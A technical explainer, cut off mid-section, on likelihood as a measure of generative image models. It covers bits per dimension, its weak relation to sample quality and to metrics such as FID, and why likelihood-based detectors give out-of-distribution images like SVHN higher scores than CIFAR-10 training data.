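# Likelihood as a measure of generative models, and its failure to detect outliers and adversarial inputs

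## What is a model's likelihood, and why use it to find outliers?

A generative model is a statistical model that learns from examples, such as photographs, and can then produce new ones that resemble them. Many generative models can also take any input and compute how probable it is under the distribution they have learned. This number is called the likelihood, and most papers report its logarithm. Researchers train models by increasing the likelihood of the training examples, and they also use likelihood to rank models. Since the 1990s, they have also proposed using it to detect inputs unlike the training data.

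A model can be generative even if its likelihood can't be readily computed. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) calls a model generative if it specifies some mechanism for producing samples like the data, for instance by passing random noise through a learned function. Generative adversarial networks, which train an image-making network against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images, are an example of a generative model without a readily computable likelihood.

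### Density, probability mass and bits per dimension

For continuous inputs a model defines a density p(x), and a density is not a probability. A probability comes from integrating the density over a region R:

$$P(R) = \int_R p(x)\,dx$$

Integrating the density over a region R gives the probability mass of R, the chance that a sample falls there. Density at a point can exceed 1 (a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has density 10), and a region of very high density can hold almost no mass if it is small enough. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, point out that the density of a single input cannot be interpreted as a probability. They still call its logarithm a log-likelihood, even for inputs that look nothing like the training data, as does most of the field.

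Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255. A density model could therefore raise its log-likelihood without limit, even on test images, by placing ever narrower spikes on those numbers, without learning anything about images. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The density then implies a probability for each original image, equal to the probability mass in the unit cube that the noise fills. By Jensen's inequality, the average log-density of the noisy images cannot exceed the average log-probability of the originals under this implied discrete model.

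Since log-likelihood grows with the size of the image, papers often divide by the number of input values D and switch to base 2:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

A lower number of bits per dimension means a higher likelihood. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) reported 3.14 bits per dimension for its PixelCNN model on small colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values, so a whole image takes about 9,646 bits, equivalent to a log-likelihood of roughly −6,686 in natural logarithms. A compression scheme built on the model would need about 3.14 bits, plus a small overhead, to store each colour value without loss. A model that treats all 256 values as equally probable needs 8.00 bits per value, and the best model in the paper reached 3.00.

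Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to very large ratios of probability. If one 32 by 32 color image scores 0.01 bits per dimension lower than another, the model assigns it nearly 1.8 billion times the probability. A difference of one bit per dimension gives a ratio of 2 to the power 3,072, which has more than 900 digits.

### What maximum likelihood optimises

Maximum likelihood training looks for the parameters θ that make the average log-likelihood of the training examples as high as possible. This also brings the model closer to the data distribution in a precise sense. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model is the average, over inputs from the data distribution, of the log ratio between the true density and the model's:

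$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big] = -H(\text{data}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

H(data) is the entropy of the data, the average of −log p_data(x), and it measures how unpredictable the data are. It does not depend on θ, so any change to θ that raises the average log-likelihood lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

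Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, write a model's average log-likelihood as minus the KL divergence minus the entropy of the data. KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-likelihood is at most −H(data), and only a model that matches the data distribution reaches that value. Nobody knows the entropy of natural photographs, so we can't tell from a score of 3.00 bits per dimension how much a model could still improve. But when two models are evaluated on the same data, the unknown entropy cancels, and the gap between their average log-likelihoods is exactly the gap between their KL divergences, which is a good reason to take likelihood seriously as a measure of generative models.

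KL divergence is asymmetric. If the model gives zero density to a region where data occur, KL(data||model) is infinite. Training therefore pushes the model to cover all the data, a tendency that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls mode covering. Density where no data occur is penalized only indirectly, because total mass must equal one and any mass placed there leaves less for other regions.

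### How different models arrive at a likelihood

Autoregressive models break an input into a sequence and predict each value from the ones before it. The likelihood is the product of those predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

PixelCNN goes through an image row by row, and through red, green and blue within each pixel. At each step it produces a distribution over the 256 possible values, so it can compute the image's log-likelihood exactly. Most language models do the same with pieces of text.

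A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image x arises from a hidden code z, so p(x) is an integral over all possible codes. This integral is intractable when a neural network maps codes to images, so a second network produces likely codes for x. Training raises a lower bound on log p(x) computed from these codes.

Normalizing flows use an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size, where z follows a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact log-likelihood:

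$$\log p_x(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of z under the simple distribution. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. For example, if a single pixel value is spread evenly between 0 and 256 and f divides it by 256, the result is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1, so the first term is zero. The derivative of f is 1/256, whose base-2 logarithm is −8, which gives the uniform model's 8.00 bits per dimension. In real flows such as Glow, which Nalisnick and colleagues studied most closely, f is a long stack of layers. Many layers copy half of the values unchanged and use them to compute the scale and shift for the other half, because that keeps the determinant easy to compute.

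Diffusion models learn to undo a process that gradually turns data into noise. Their common training objectives correspond to bounds on the log-likelihood, but there is also a route to an exact value. As *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives, the random denoising process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow ordinary differential equation, which passes through the same distribution at every moment. Flow-matching models learn a velocity field v for such an equation directly. In both cases one follows the input x₁ back along its path to a noise vector x₀ and adds up the change in volume on the way:

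$$\log p(x_1) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(x_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_x v(x_s, s)\big)\,ds$$

This is the flow formula with a continuous path in place of a stack of layers. *Aligning Latent Spaces with Flow Priors* (2025) notes that the calculation often takes a lot of computation, since it requires both a differential-equation solver and the trace of a large matrix of derivatives. The formula is exact, but solvers take finite steps, so the computed likelihood is approximate.

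### Inputs that do not belong

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, as opposed to an in-distribution one, comes from a different distribution than the training data. A photograph of a house number is OOD for a model trained only on images of animals and vehicles, regardless of the likelihood the model assigns it.

An "outlier" is a single input that a detector ought to flag, wherever it came from. It could be the house number, or a corrupted or very strange photograph from the same source as the training set. *A Unifying Review* (2020), a survey of anomaly detection, treats "outlier" and "novelty" as other names for an anomaly. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a 1969 definition of an outlier as one that appears to "deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. They object that this definition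 doesn't specify what counts as deviation or how much deviation is marked. For example, two images can be close pixel by pixel and still show quite different things.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A standard example is a picture of a dog with faint noise added, which a classifier labels a truck but a person still sees as a dog. Whether the altered picture is adversarial depends on the classifier, since another one may still label it correctly. Adversarial examples need not look unusual, whereas most OOD test images are easy to spot by eye.

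### Bishop's threshold

All three matter because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes and has no built-in way to flag an input unlike anything in its training set. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a network that misclassifies a handwritten digit with high confidence when the digit is rotated.

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed a check for novel inputs, which he worried would lead a network for monitoring oil flow in pipelines into errors once it was in routine use. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) states the rule in modern form. The user fits a density model to the training inputs and chooses a threshold λ, for example so that the region where p(x) > λ holds 95% of the probability mass. The detector accepts a new input if its density is above λ and otherwise treats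 it as an outlier. With that choice of λ, it will also flag about one normal input in twenty. The user can adjust λ to trade false alarms against misses.

The rule had a lot going for it. A classifier has seen few examples in regions of low density, so those are the regions where its answers deserve the least trust. Nobody has to collect examples of outliers in advance, which is just as well, since the dangerous ones tend to be those that nobody thought of. There are infinitely many ways to mark off a region holding 95% of the mass, and the density threshold picks the most compact of them, the one with the smallest volume. (To treat compactness as the right criterion is to assume something about how outliers are spread through the input space.)

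Maximum likelihood training also seemed to produce an outlier detector with no extra work. Training raises the density of the examples, and because total probability mass is fixed, the density of everything else should fall. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe this reasoning as naive but natural for a sufficiently powerful model. The word "likelihood" probably made the idea more appealing. Le Lan and Dinh observe that anomalies are by definition unlikely, which easily leads people to expect them to have a low "likelihood". Panelists at a 2017 machine learning meeting were still recommending likelihood for detecting outliers, a year before Nalisnick and colleagues showed that it could fail badly on images.

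### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen outlier as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal input.

Suppose a detector uses bits per dimension as its anomaly score, and three normal images score 3.1, 3.4 and 3.6 while two outliers score 3.5 and 2.4. There are six pairs of one outlier and one normal image. The first outlier scores higher than two of the normal images and the second scores higher than none, so the AUROC is 2/6, or about 0.33.

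A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 usually ranks a normal input as more anomalous than an outlier. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but this helps only if we know beforehand that the outliers will be of the kind that produces such inverted rankings. A reversed detector would miss any outlier whose likelihood is low.

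Most of the experiments on images draw on a handful of public datasets:

- CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of digits from house fronts, also 32 by 32.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers shrink to match the other sets.
- MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
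- FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST.

In a typical test, researchers train a model on one dataset and then compute log-likelihoods for two groups of unseen images, one held out from the same dataset and one from another dataset with images of the same size. CIFAR-10 is usually paired with SVHN, and FashionMNIST with MNIST. People can easily tell the datasets in each pair apart.

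## Does a higher likelihood mean a better generative model?

When researchers score two models on the same test images, the one with the higher average log-likelihood is closer to the data distribution in KL divergence. Theis and colleagues argued in 2015 that this model doesn't necessarily make better pictures or prove more useful. They showed that in high dimensions, a model's likelihood, the look of its samples and its value in an application are largely independent, so a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others.

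### A model that outputs noise 99% of the time

Take a model p with an excellent log-likelihood and a hopeless model q that outputs white noise. Build a third model m that draws from p with probability 0.01 and from q with probability 0.99. Anyone who samples from m will see noise 99 times in 100. But q(x) is never negative, so for every image x

$$\log m(x) = \log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \ge \log\big[0.01\,p(x)\big] = \log p(x) - \log 100$$

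Log 100 is about 4.61 nats (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood in natural logarithms). The mixture's log-likelihood is at most that far below log p(x), however large the image, whereas log p(x) grows in proportion to the number of pixels. For a 32 by 32 colour image, 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension. PixelCNN's 3.14 bits per dimension and the 3.00 of the best model in the same paper differ by nearly 300 nats, and gaps between models of CIFAR-10 can be thousands of nats. A ranking by likelihood would put the mixture, which mostly generates noise, just below p and above every model that trails p by more than 4.61 nats.

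A model can have a high likelihood and still produce mostly bad samples, because KL(data||model) penalises bad samples only through the probability mass they use up. Giving 99% of the mass to bad samples divides the density of real images by 100, which is tiny compared with the likelihood ratios between ordinary models.

### A model that stores its training images

The opposite failure is even easier to build. A lookup table that outputs stored training images at random produces flawless samples. To give it a density, place a narrow Gaussian around each of the N stored images:

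$$q(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x_n,\, \varepsilon^2 I)$$

If ε is small enough, the added noise is invisible, but a new test image lies far from every stored one relative to ε. Suppose ε is one grey level and the closest stored image differs from the test image by 20 levels in a typical colour value. The squared distance alone adds 20²/2 = 200 nats per value to the negative log-likelihood, so the score is about 290 bits per dimension, compared with 8.00 for uniform guessing.

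We can also replace the white noise in the first mixture with this lookup table. Then 99% of the outputs look like photographs, and the log-likelihood still falls by at most 4.61 nats. We can make any density model produce convincing samples this way while barely lowering its log-likelihood.

Researchers often check whether a model has copied its training data by showing generated images beside their nearest neighbours in the training set. This check is weak, because a model that stored slightly shifted copies of the training images would pass it. Theis and colleagues cut a 28 by 28 window from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels. The images hardly changed, but in one example a shift of two pixels changed the nearest neighbour.

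Both constructions are artificial. Theis and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Gerhard and colleagues as evidence on the other side, in which models with higher likelihood produced samples that were better at fooling people. But the image patches in that study were small, and all the models were trained to minimise KL divergence, so the correlation may not hold across models with different training objectives.

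In a toy experiment, Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from several clusters. Minimising KL divergence gave a wide Gaussian that covered all the data and a lot of empty space between the clusters. Two other objectives, one of them related to the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs), gave a narrow Gaussian that covered only one cluster. The wide Gaussian has a better likelihood than the narrow one but produces less plausible samples.

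### Parzen windows

A GAN's likelihood is hard to compute, so for some years researchers estimated it from samples. They drew images from the model (usually 10,000), placed a Gaussian on each, and computed the log-likelihood of test images under the resulting mixture. This is a Parzen window estimate. Theis and colleagues found that even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, getting close to the true log-likelihood would take an infeasible number of samples.

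Besides being inaccurate, the Parzen estimate ranks models incorrectly. On MNIST, an early diffusion model scored 220 nats and a GAN 225, while real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243. Theis and colleagues then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to summarise the training set as 10,000 average images, and generated samples by picking among these at random. This model scored 313, the best result in the table, although its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity. This is probably because k-means chooses averages that are as close as possible to the data, and the Parzen score is higher when samples are close to test images. Because the estimate ranks these averages above the true distribution, it is no use for choosing models, and Theis and colleagues advised against it except where an application specifically calls for it.

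### When two likelihoods can be compared

Exact likelihoods are comparable only if researchers dequantise the pixel values, which means adding noise so that a model cannot raise its score by placing narrow spikes of density on the discrete values. Without this noise, making every spike a thousand times narrower improves the score by about 10 bits per dimension, while the probability of each actual image stays the same.

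Write P(x) for the true probability of a whole-number image, q for the model's density and Q(x) for the mass that q places in the unit cube above x. With uniform noise u, the inequality behind this remedy is

$$\sum_x P(x)\int \log q(x+u)\,du \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\log\int q(x+u)\,du \;=\; \sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)$$

The left side is the score that a benchmark reports. A spike no longer raises this score, because the noise spreads test points across the whole cube and most of them miss the spike.

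Small differences in likelihood between papers are hard to interpret when the papers use different noise or different bounds. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, replaced uniform noise with other kinds and derived a new bound on the likelihood. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the usual variational bound gave 2.69 bits per dimension and theirs gave 2.49. The difference is more than 400 nats per image, about ninety times the log-likelihood lost in the 99% noise mixture. They also found that increasing the noise improved the likelihood score but made the samples slightly worse. The inequality above doesn't cover Gaussian noise, because it assumes uniform noise that stays inside the cube.

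### What likelihood is good for

Likelihood predicts file length in lossless compression, and real coders come close to the predicted length. Shen and colleagues list a diffusion model called VDM with a likelihood of 2.65 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and an actual compressed length of 2.72. Their own model compressed the images to 2.57, and FLIF, a conventional lossless image format, needed 4.14. For someone who wants small files, a higher likelihood does mean a better model. The noise mixture is also a good model by this measure, since it adds at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to the file for a whole image.

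Likelihood also penalises a model for leaving out part of the data. The penalty is infinite if the model gives some images zero density, but much smaller if it only makes them too rare. If horses are a tenth of the data and the model gives each horse image a thousandth of the density it should, the average log-likelihood falls by only 0.1 × log 1000, or about 0.7 nats.

Theis and colleagues offer a further defence, which is that the noise mixture would still work well in many applications. Suppose each component also predicts a quantity y from x, such as a class label or the missing part of a picture. For a given x, the mixture's prediction is a weighted average of the two components' predictions, and by Bayes' rule the good component gets the weight

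$$\alpha = \frac{0.01\,p(x)}{0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)} = \sigma\big(\log p(x) - \log q(x) - \log 99\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which approaches 1 for large positive inputs. On a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, PixelCNN at 3.14 bits per dimension beats uniform noise at 8.00 by more than 10,000 nats, while log 99 is about 4.6. So α is 1 for all practical purposes, and the mixture classifies images and fills in missing regions almost exactly as p would. Its samples look terrible because sampling uses the prior weights of 0.01 and 0.99. In classification the image itself reveals which component to trust. (Whether p classifies well in the first place is a separate matter, since maximum likelihood does not train for it.)

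None of this helps someone who wants to generate pictures. Theis and colleagues thought it appropriate to judge image generators by how their samples look, and researchers later automated that judgement. Language modellers face a related question about perplexity, their usual form of likelihood.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The standard automatic measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), where they objected that likelihood depends heavily on assumptions about noise and that single samples can dominate it. To compute an FID, one generates 50,000 images and passes them through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects. A late layer turns each image into a vector of 2,048 features. One then takes the mean m and covariance C of these vectors, does the same for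 real images to get m_r and C_r, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_r\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_r - 2(C\,C_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

This is the squared Fréchet distance, also called the Wasserstein-2 distance, between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. With a single feature, it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lower is better, and it is 0 only when the means and covariances match.

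Matching means and covariances is a weak requirement. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) drew two different pentagons of points with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them was 0. They also scored random subsets of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training photographs against the full training set. A subset of 10,000 images had an FID of 4.13, and one of 50,000 had 0.85. A lookup table holding about 4% of the training images would therefore get a lower FID than most trained generators can reach.

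The Inception features used to compute FID also cause problems. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) surveys criticisms, including that these features fail statistical tests for being Gaussian on standard datasets, and that resizing the same images in different ways can shift FID by several points. In extreme cases, further degrading the images can improve the score, according to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026). A network trained for recognition also learns to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people readily notice, which *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) describes as a fundamental mismatch.

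The Fréchet Inception Distance also requires many images. Estimating a covariance matrix for its 2,048 features takes well over 2,048 images, so researchers usually generate 10,000 or 50,000, as *MIND* (2026) explains. The remaining error can still affect comparisons between models, according to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026).

Training directly on FID has given the clearest evidence against relying on it alone. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing ImageNet generators to minimise FID and reached an FID of 0.72. Real photographs from the validation set score 1.68, so by this measure the generated images were closer to the training data. In a preference study, people still favoured the real photographs over images from the best generator tested.

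Yang and colleagues also measured the distance with other feature networks. One small generator they tuned on Inception features reached an FID of 0.81, but when measured with SigLIP, a newer network trained on images and text, its images were 26 times as far from the training set as real validation images. When they tuned the same generator on SigLIP features instead, its FID worsened to 7.71, but the objects in its images looked better formed.

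### Precision and recall

FID is a single number, so it can't show whether a model makes bad images or too narrow a range of good ones. Precision and recall measure quality and range separately. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) computes its version of them from the feature vectors of 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. It draws a sphere around each real vector, just large enough to reach the third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated vectors.

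Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. One version made good faces with reduced variety. Another kept the variety, but nearly all its faces were poor. The two had almost the same FID, but the second had much lower precision. Conversely, the model BigGAN got quite a good FID for lemons and broccoli, even though its recall showed that it missed much of the variety in the real photographs.

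The spheres are a crude measure of realism because they can be very large in high-dimensional feature spaces, and an image counts as realistic anywhere inside one. When Vashist and colleagues corrupted 5,000 photographs until the damage was plainly visible, precision against the originals stayed at 1.00. When they compared real ImageNet images with other real ones, using spheres that reached only the nearest neighbour, precision and recall were both about 0.5, so even a perfect generator would have scored no better. Yang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.75 for real validation images and 0.82 for some generators, although generated images can't be more realistic than real photographs.

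*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) noted that precision resembles the old Parzen window estimate, and proposed replacing it with density, which counts how many spheres around real images contain each generated image. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on simple cases with known answers. Density did best among the measures of realism, meeting 18 of 30 criteria. Every measure failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and agreed in many others. Räisä and colleagues concede that an imperfect measure can still help compare models, but they consider none of the six pairs fit to establish whether a model is good in absolute terms.

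A lookup table also does well on both precision and recall. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, therefore added a third measure, authenticity, which estimates the share of samples that are not copies of training examples. They found that some well-known models scored high on realism and variety because they had memorised training examples. Likelihood on held-out images detects a pure lookup table better than any of the sample-based scores, because such a table does so badly on it. But it won't detect a lookup table mixed with a good density model.

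### Likelihood and Fréchet distance in diffusion models

Diffusion models can be used to compare the two kinds of score on real systems, since they produce excellent images and have computable likelihoods. The results look much like what the 2015 argument described. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares EDM, designed for image quality, with VDM, designed for likelihood, and each scores clearly better on the measure it was designed for. The table adds results that Esfandiari and colleagues or Shen and colleagues collected from other work. Methods of computing likelihood differ somewhat between rows.

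| Model on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension | FID | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 | Esfandiari and colleagues |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 | Esfandiari and colleagues |
| EDM and VDM merged | 2.63 | 2.01 | Esfandiari and colleagues |
| CTM | 2.43 | 1.87 | Esfandiari and colleagues |
| MuLAN | 2.55 | 17.62 | Shen and colleagues |
| W-PCDM, VDM weighting | 2.35 | 6.23 | Shen and colleagues |
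| W-PCDM, EDM weighting | 10.31 | 2.42 | Shen and colleagues |

The two W-PCDM rows come from one kind of model trained with two weightings of the same loss. One weighting gives the best likelihood in the table. The other gives much better images but a likelihood score of 10.31 bits per dimension, which is worse than the 8.00 of uniform guessing.

The weighting matters because a diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels. At high noise levels it predicts the overall structure of the picture, which largely determines how good the picture looks. At low levels only fine pixel detail remains to be predicted. People barely notice this detail, but it strongly affects likelihood. Training therefore favours appearance when it emphasises high noise levels and likelihood when it emphasises low ones.

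Esfandiari and colleagues tested this explanation by joining the two models without retraining either. EDM removes the heavy noise, and VDM removes the last, almost imperceptible noise. The merged model matches EDM's FID and VDM's likelihood. Compared with EDM alone, its likelihood improves by more than 1,200 nats per image, while FID changes by only 0.01. So a large difference in likelihood between two good models can come almost entirely from imperceptible detail.

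The merged model also shows that the trade-off can be avoided. CTM scores well on both measures, with the help of an adversarial loss and data augmentation, and *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a likelihood-based objective improved both compared with the usual training loss. But progress on one is a poor predictor of progress on the other. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of combining several diffusion models, found that the training loss, which is closely related to likelihood, did not reliably predict how FID would change.

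Likelihood also doesn't reliably pick out the good images from a single model. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) generated 12,000 images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. The top-ranked images were mostly simple, with clean backgrounds, and not necessarily of higher quality.

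## Do generative models give unfamiliar images low likelihood?

Bishop's threshold catches outliers only if the model gives them lower likelihood than normal inputs. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested three common kinds of generative model on images and found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can give higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to their own training images. This is called likelihood inversion, or the "likelihood paradox" in papers such as *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

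### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one copy of the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. They shrank the model to fit on a single graphics processor, but it scored 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, close to the full-sized version's 3.35 (lower numbers mean higher likelihood). They then scored images from other sources.

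| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Test images from SVHN or MNIST | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A single flat shade (grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A compression scheme built on this model would need about 10,600 bits for an average CIFAR-10 test photograph but only 7,300 for an average SVHN house number. The gap is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image. For the smaller greyscale images, the gap is about 880 bits.

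A few extreme images could distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the log-likelihoods of the individual images. The whole distribution had shifted towards higher values for both SVHN and MNIST.

Training on similar images still raises their likelihood. A Glow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 on SVHN test images, about 1,000 bits per image better than the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. But this compares two models on the same images, which is the comparison maximum likelihood is good for. An outlier detector uses one model to compare different images, and nothing in the training objective directly ensures that familiar images get higher likelihood than unfamiliar ones.

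The flat images received the highest likelihood of all, although they depict nothing. Noise received a far lower likelihood than uniform guessing would give it (8.00 bits), so likelihood does detect some outliers.

### Attempts to remove the effect

The inversion also occurred with other datasets. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA's faces. One trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a set like CIFAR-10 with a hundred other classes) than to ImageNet, but the difference was large only for SVHN.

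Real NVP, an older flow, gave the same result as Glow, and so did PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder on both main pairs of datasets. These models compute likelihood in quite different ways, so a property of flows can't be the whole cause.

The volume term at first seemed to explain why Glow gives SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. The other term, the log-density of the noise vector, was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, because the layers shift pixel values without rescaling them and the steps that mix the colour channels use fixed weights. This version still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

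Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the densities from five Glow models with different random starting weights also made almost no difference.

Swapping the datasets removed the effect. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would therefore not solve the problem. The result also suggests that the explanation involves how the two datasets differ.

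### Independent reports from 2018

Three other groups reported similar failures between September and December of that year. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) set each detector's threshold using one set of outliers and tested it on a different set, which is closer to real use. They found that thresholding the log-likelihood of PixelCNN++, a refined PixelCNN, had surprisingly low accuracy and in some settings did worse than random guessing. A simpler detector beat it on every dataset. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and flagged images with unusual reconstruction errors.

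Choi, Jang and Alemi (*WAIC, but Why?*, 2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.075 against SVHN, which means the model usually gave SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Likelihood separated noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly and did well on shrunken ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.938. It barely distinguished upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs from upright ones (0.506). The reversal seen with SVHN was milder for their variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST, which had an AUROC of 0.423 against MNIST.

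Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested the widest range of outliers in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, using a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and eight outlier sets. SVHN gave by far the worst AUROC, 0.158. Two sets of scene photographs gave about 0.75, and CIFAR-100 gave 0.524, barely better than guessing. Gaussian noise gave a perfect 1.0, but noise made only of extreme values gave 0.442. The average was 0.658, so SVHN is not representative of outliers in general, but a detector with that average would still be a poor safeguard.

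### The role of pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the flow with a constant volume term. Take a point x₀ in the middle of the data and approximate the log-likelihood near it by a second-order expansion, where g is the gradient at x₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top (x - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_0)^\top H (x - x_0)$$

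Now average this over the other dataset q, average it over the training distribution p*, and subtract. The constant cancels. If both datasets have x₀ as their mean, the gradient term averages to zero, and only the curvature is left:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of each dataset. If the log-likelihood decreases in every direction from x₀, data that stay closer to x₀ score higher on average. Under a standard Gaussian, for example, data with the same mean and half the variance score 0.25 nats per dimension higher than the Gaussian's own samples, or 768 nats higher over 3,072 dimensions.

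For the constant-volume Glow, with a Gaussian as its simple distribution, the formula reduces to one term for each colour channel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)$$

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's, summed over all pixel positions, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The α's depend on the weights that mix the channels, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Since squares are never negative, the right side is positive for practically any weights. That would explain why neither early stopping nor an ensemble made a difference. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

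The account fits most of the other results. Of the colour datasets Nalisnick and colleagues compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, which matches the order of likelihoods under the ImageNet model. Swapping the training and test datasets reverses the sign of the difference, and the inversion disappears. They also tested this directly by pulling all pixel values towards a middle grey, which shrinks the variance and, taken to its limit, produces a flat grey image. The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

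### Limits of the variance account

The formula rests on several assumptions, and some are doubtful:

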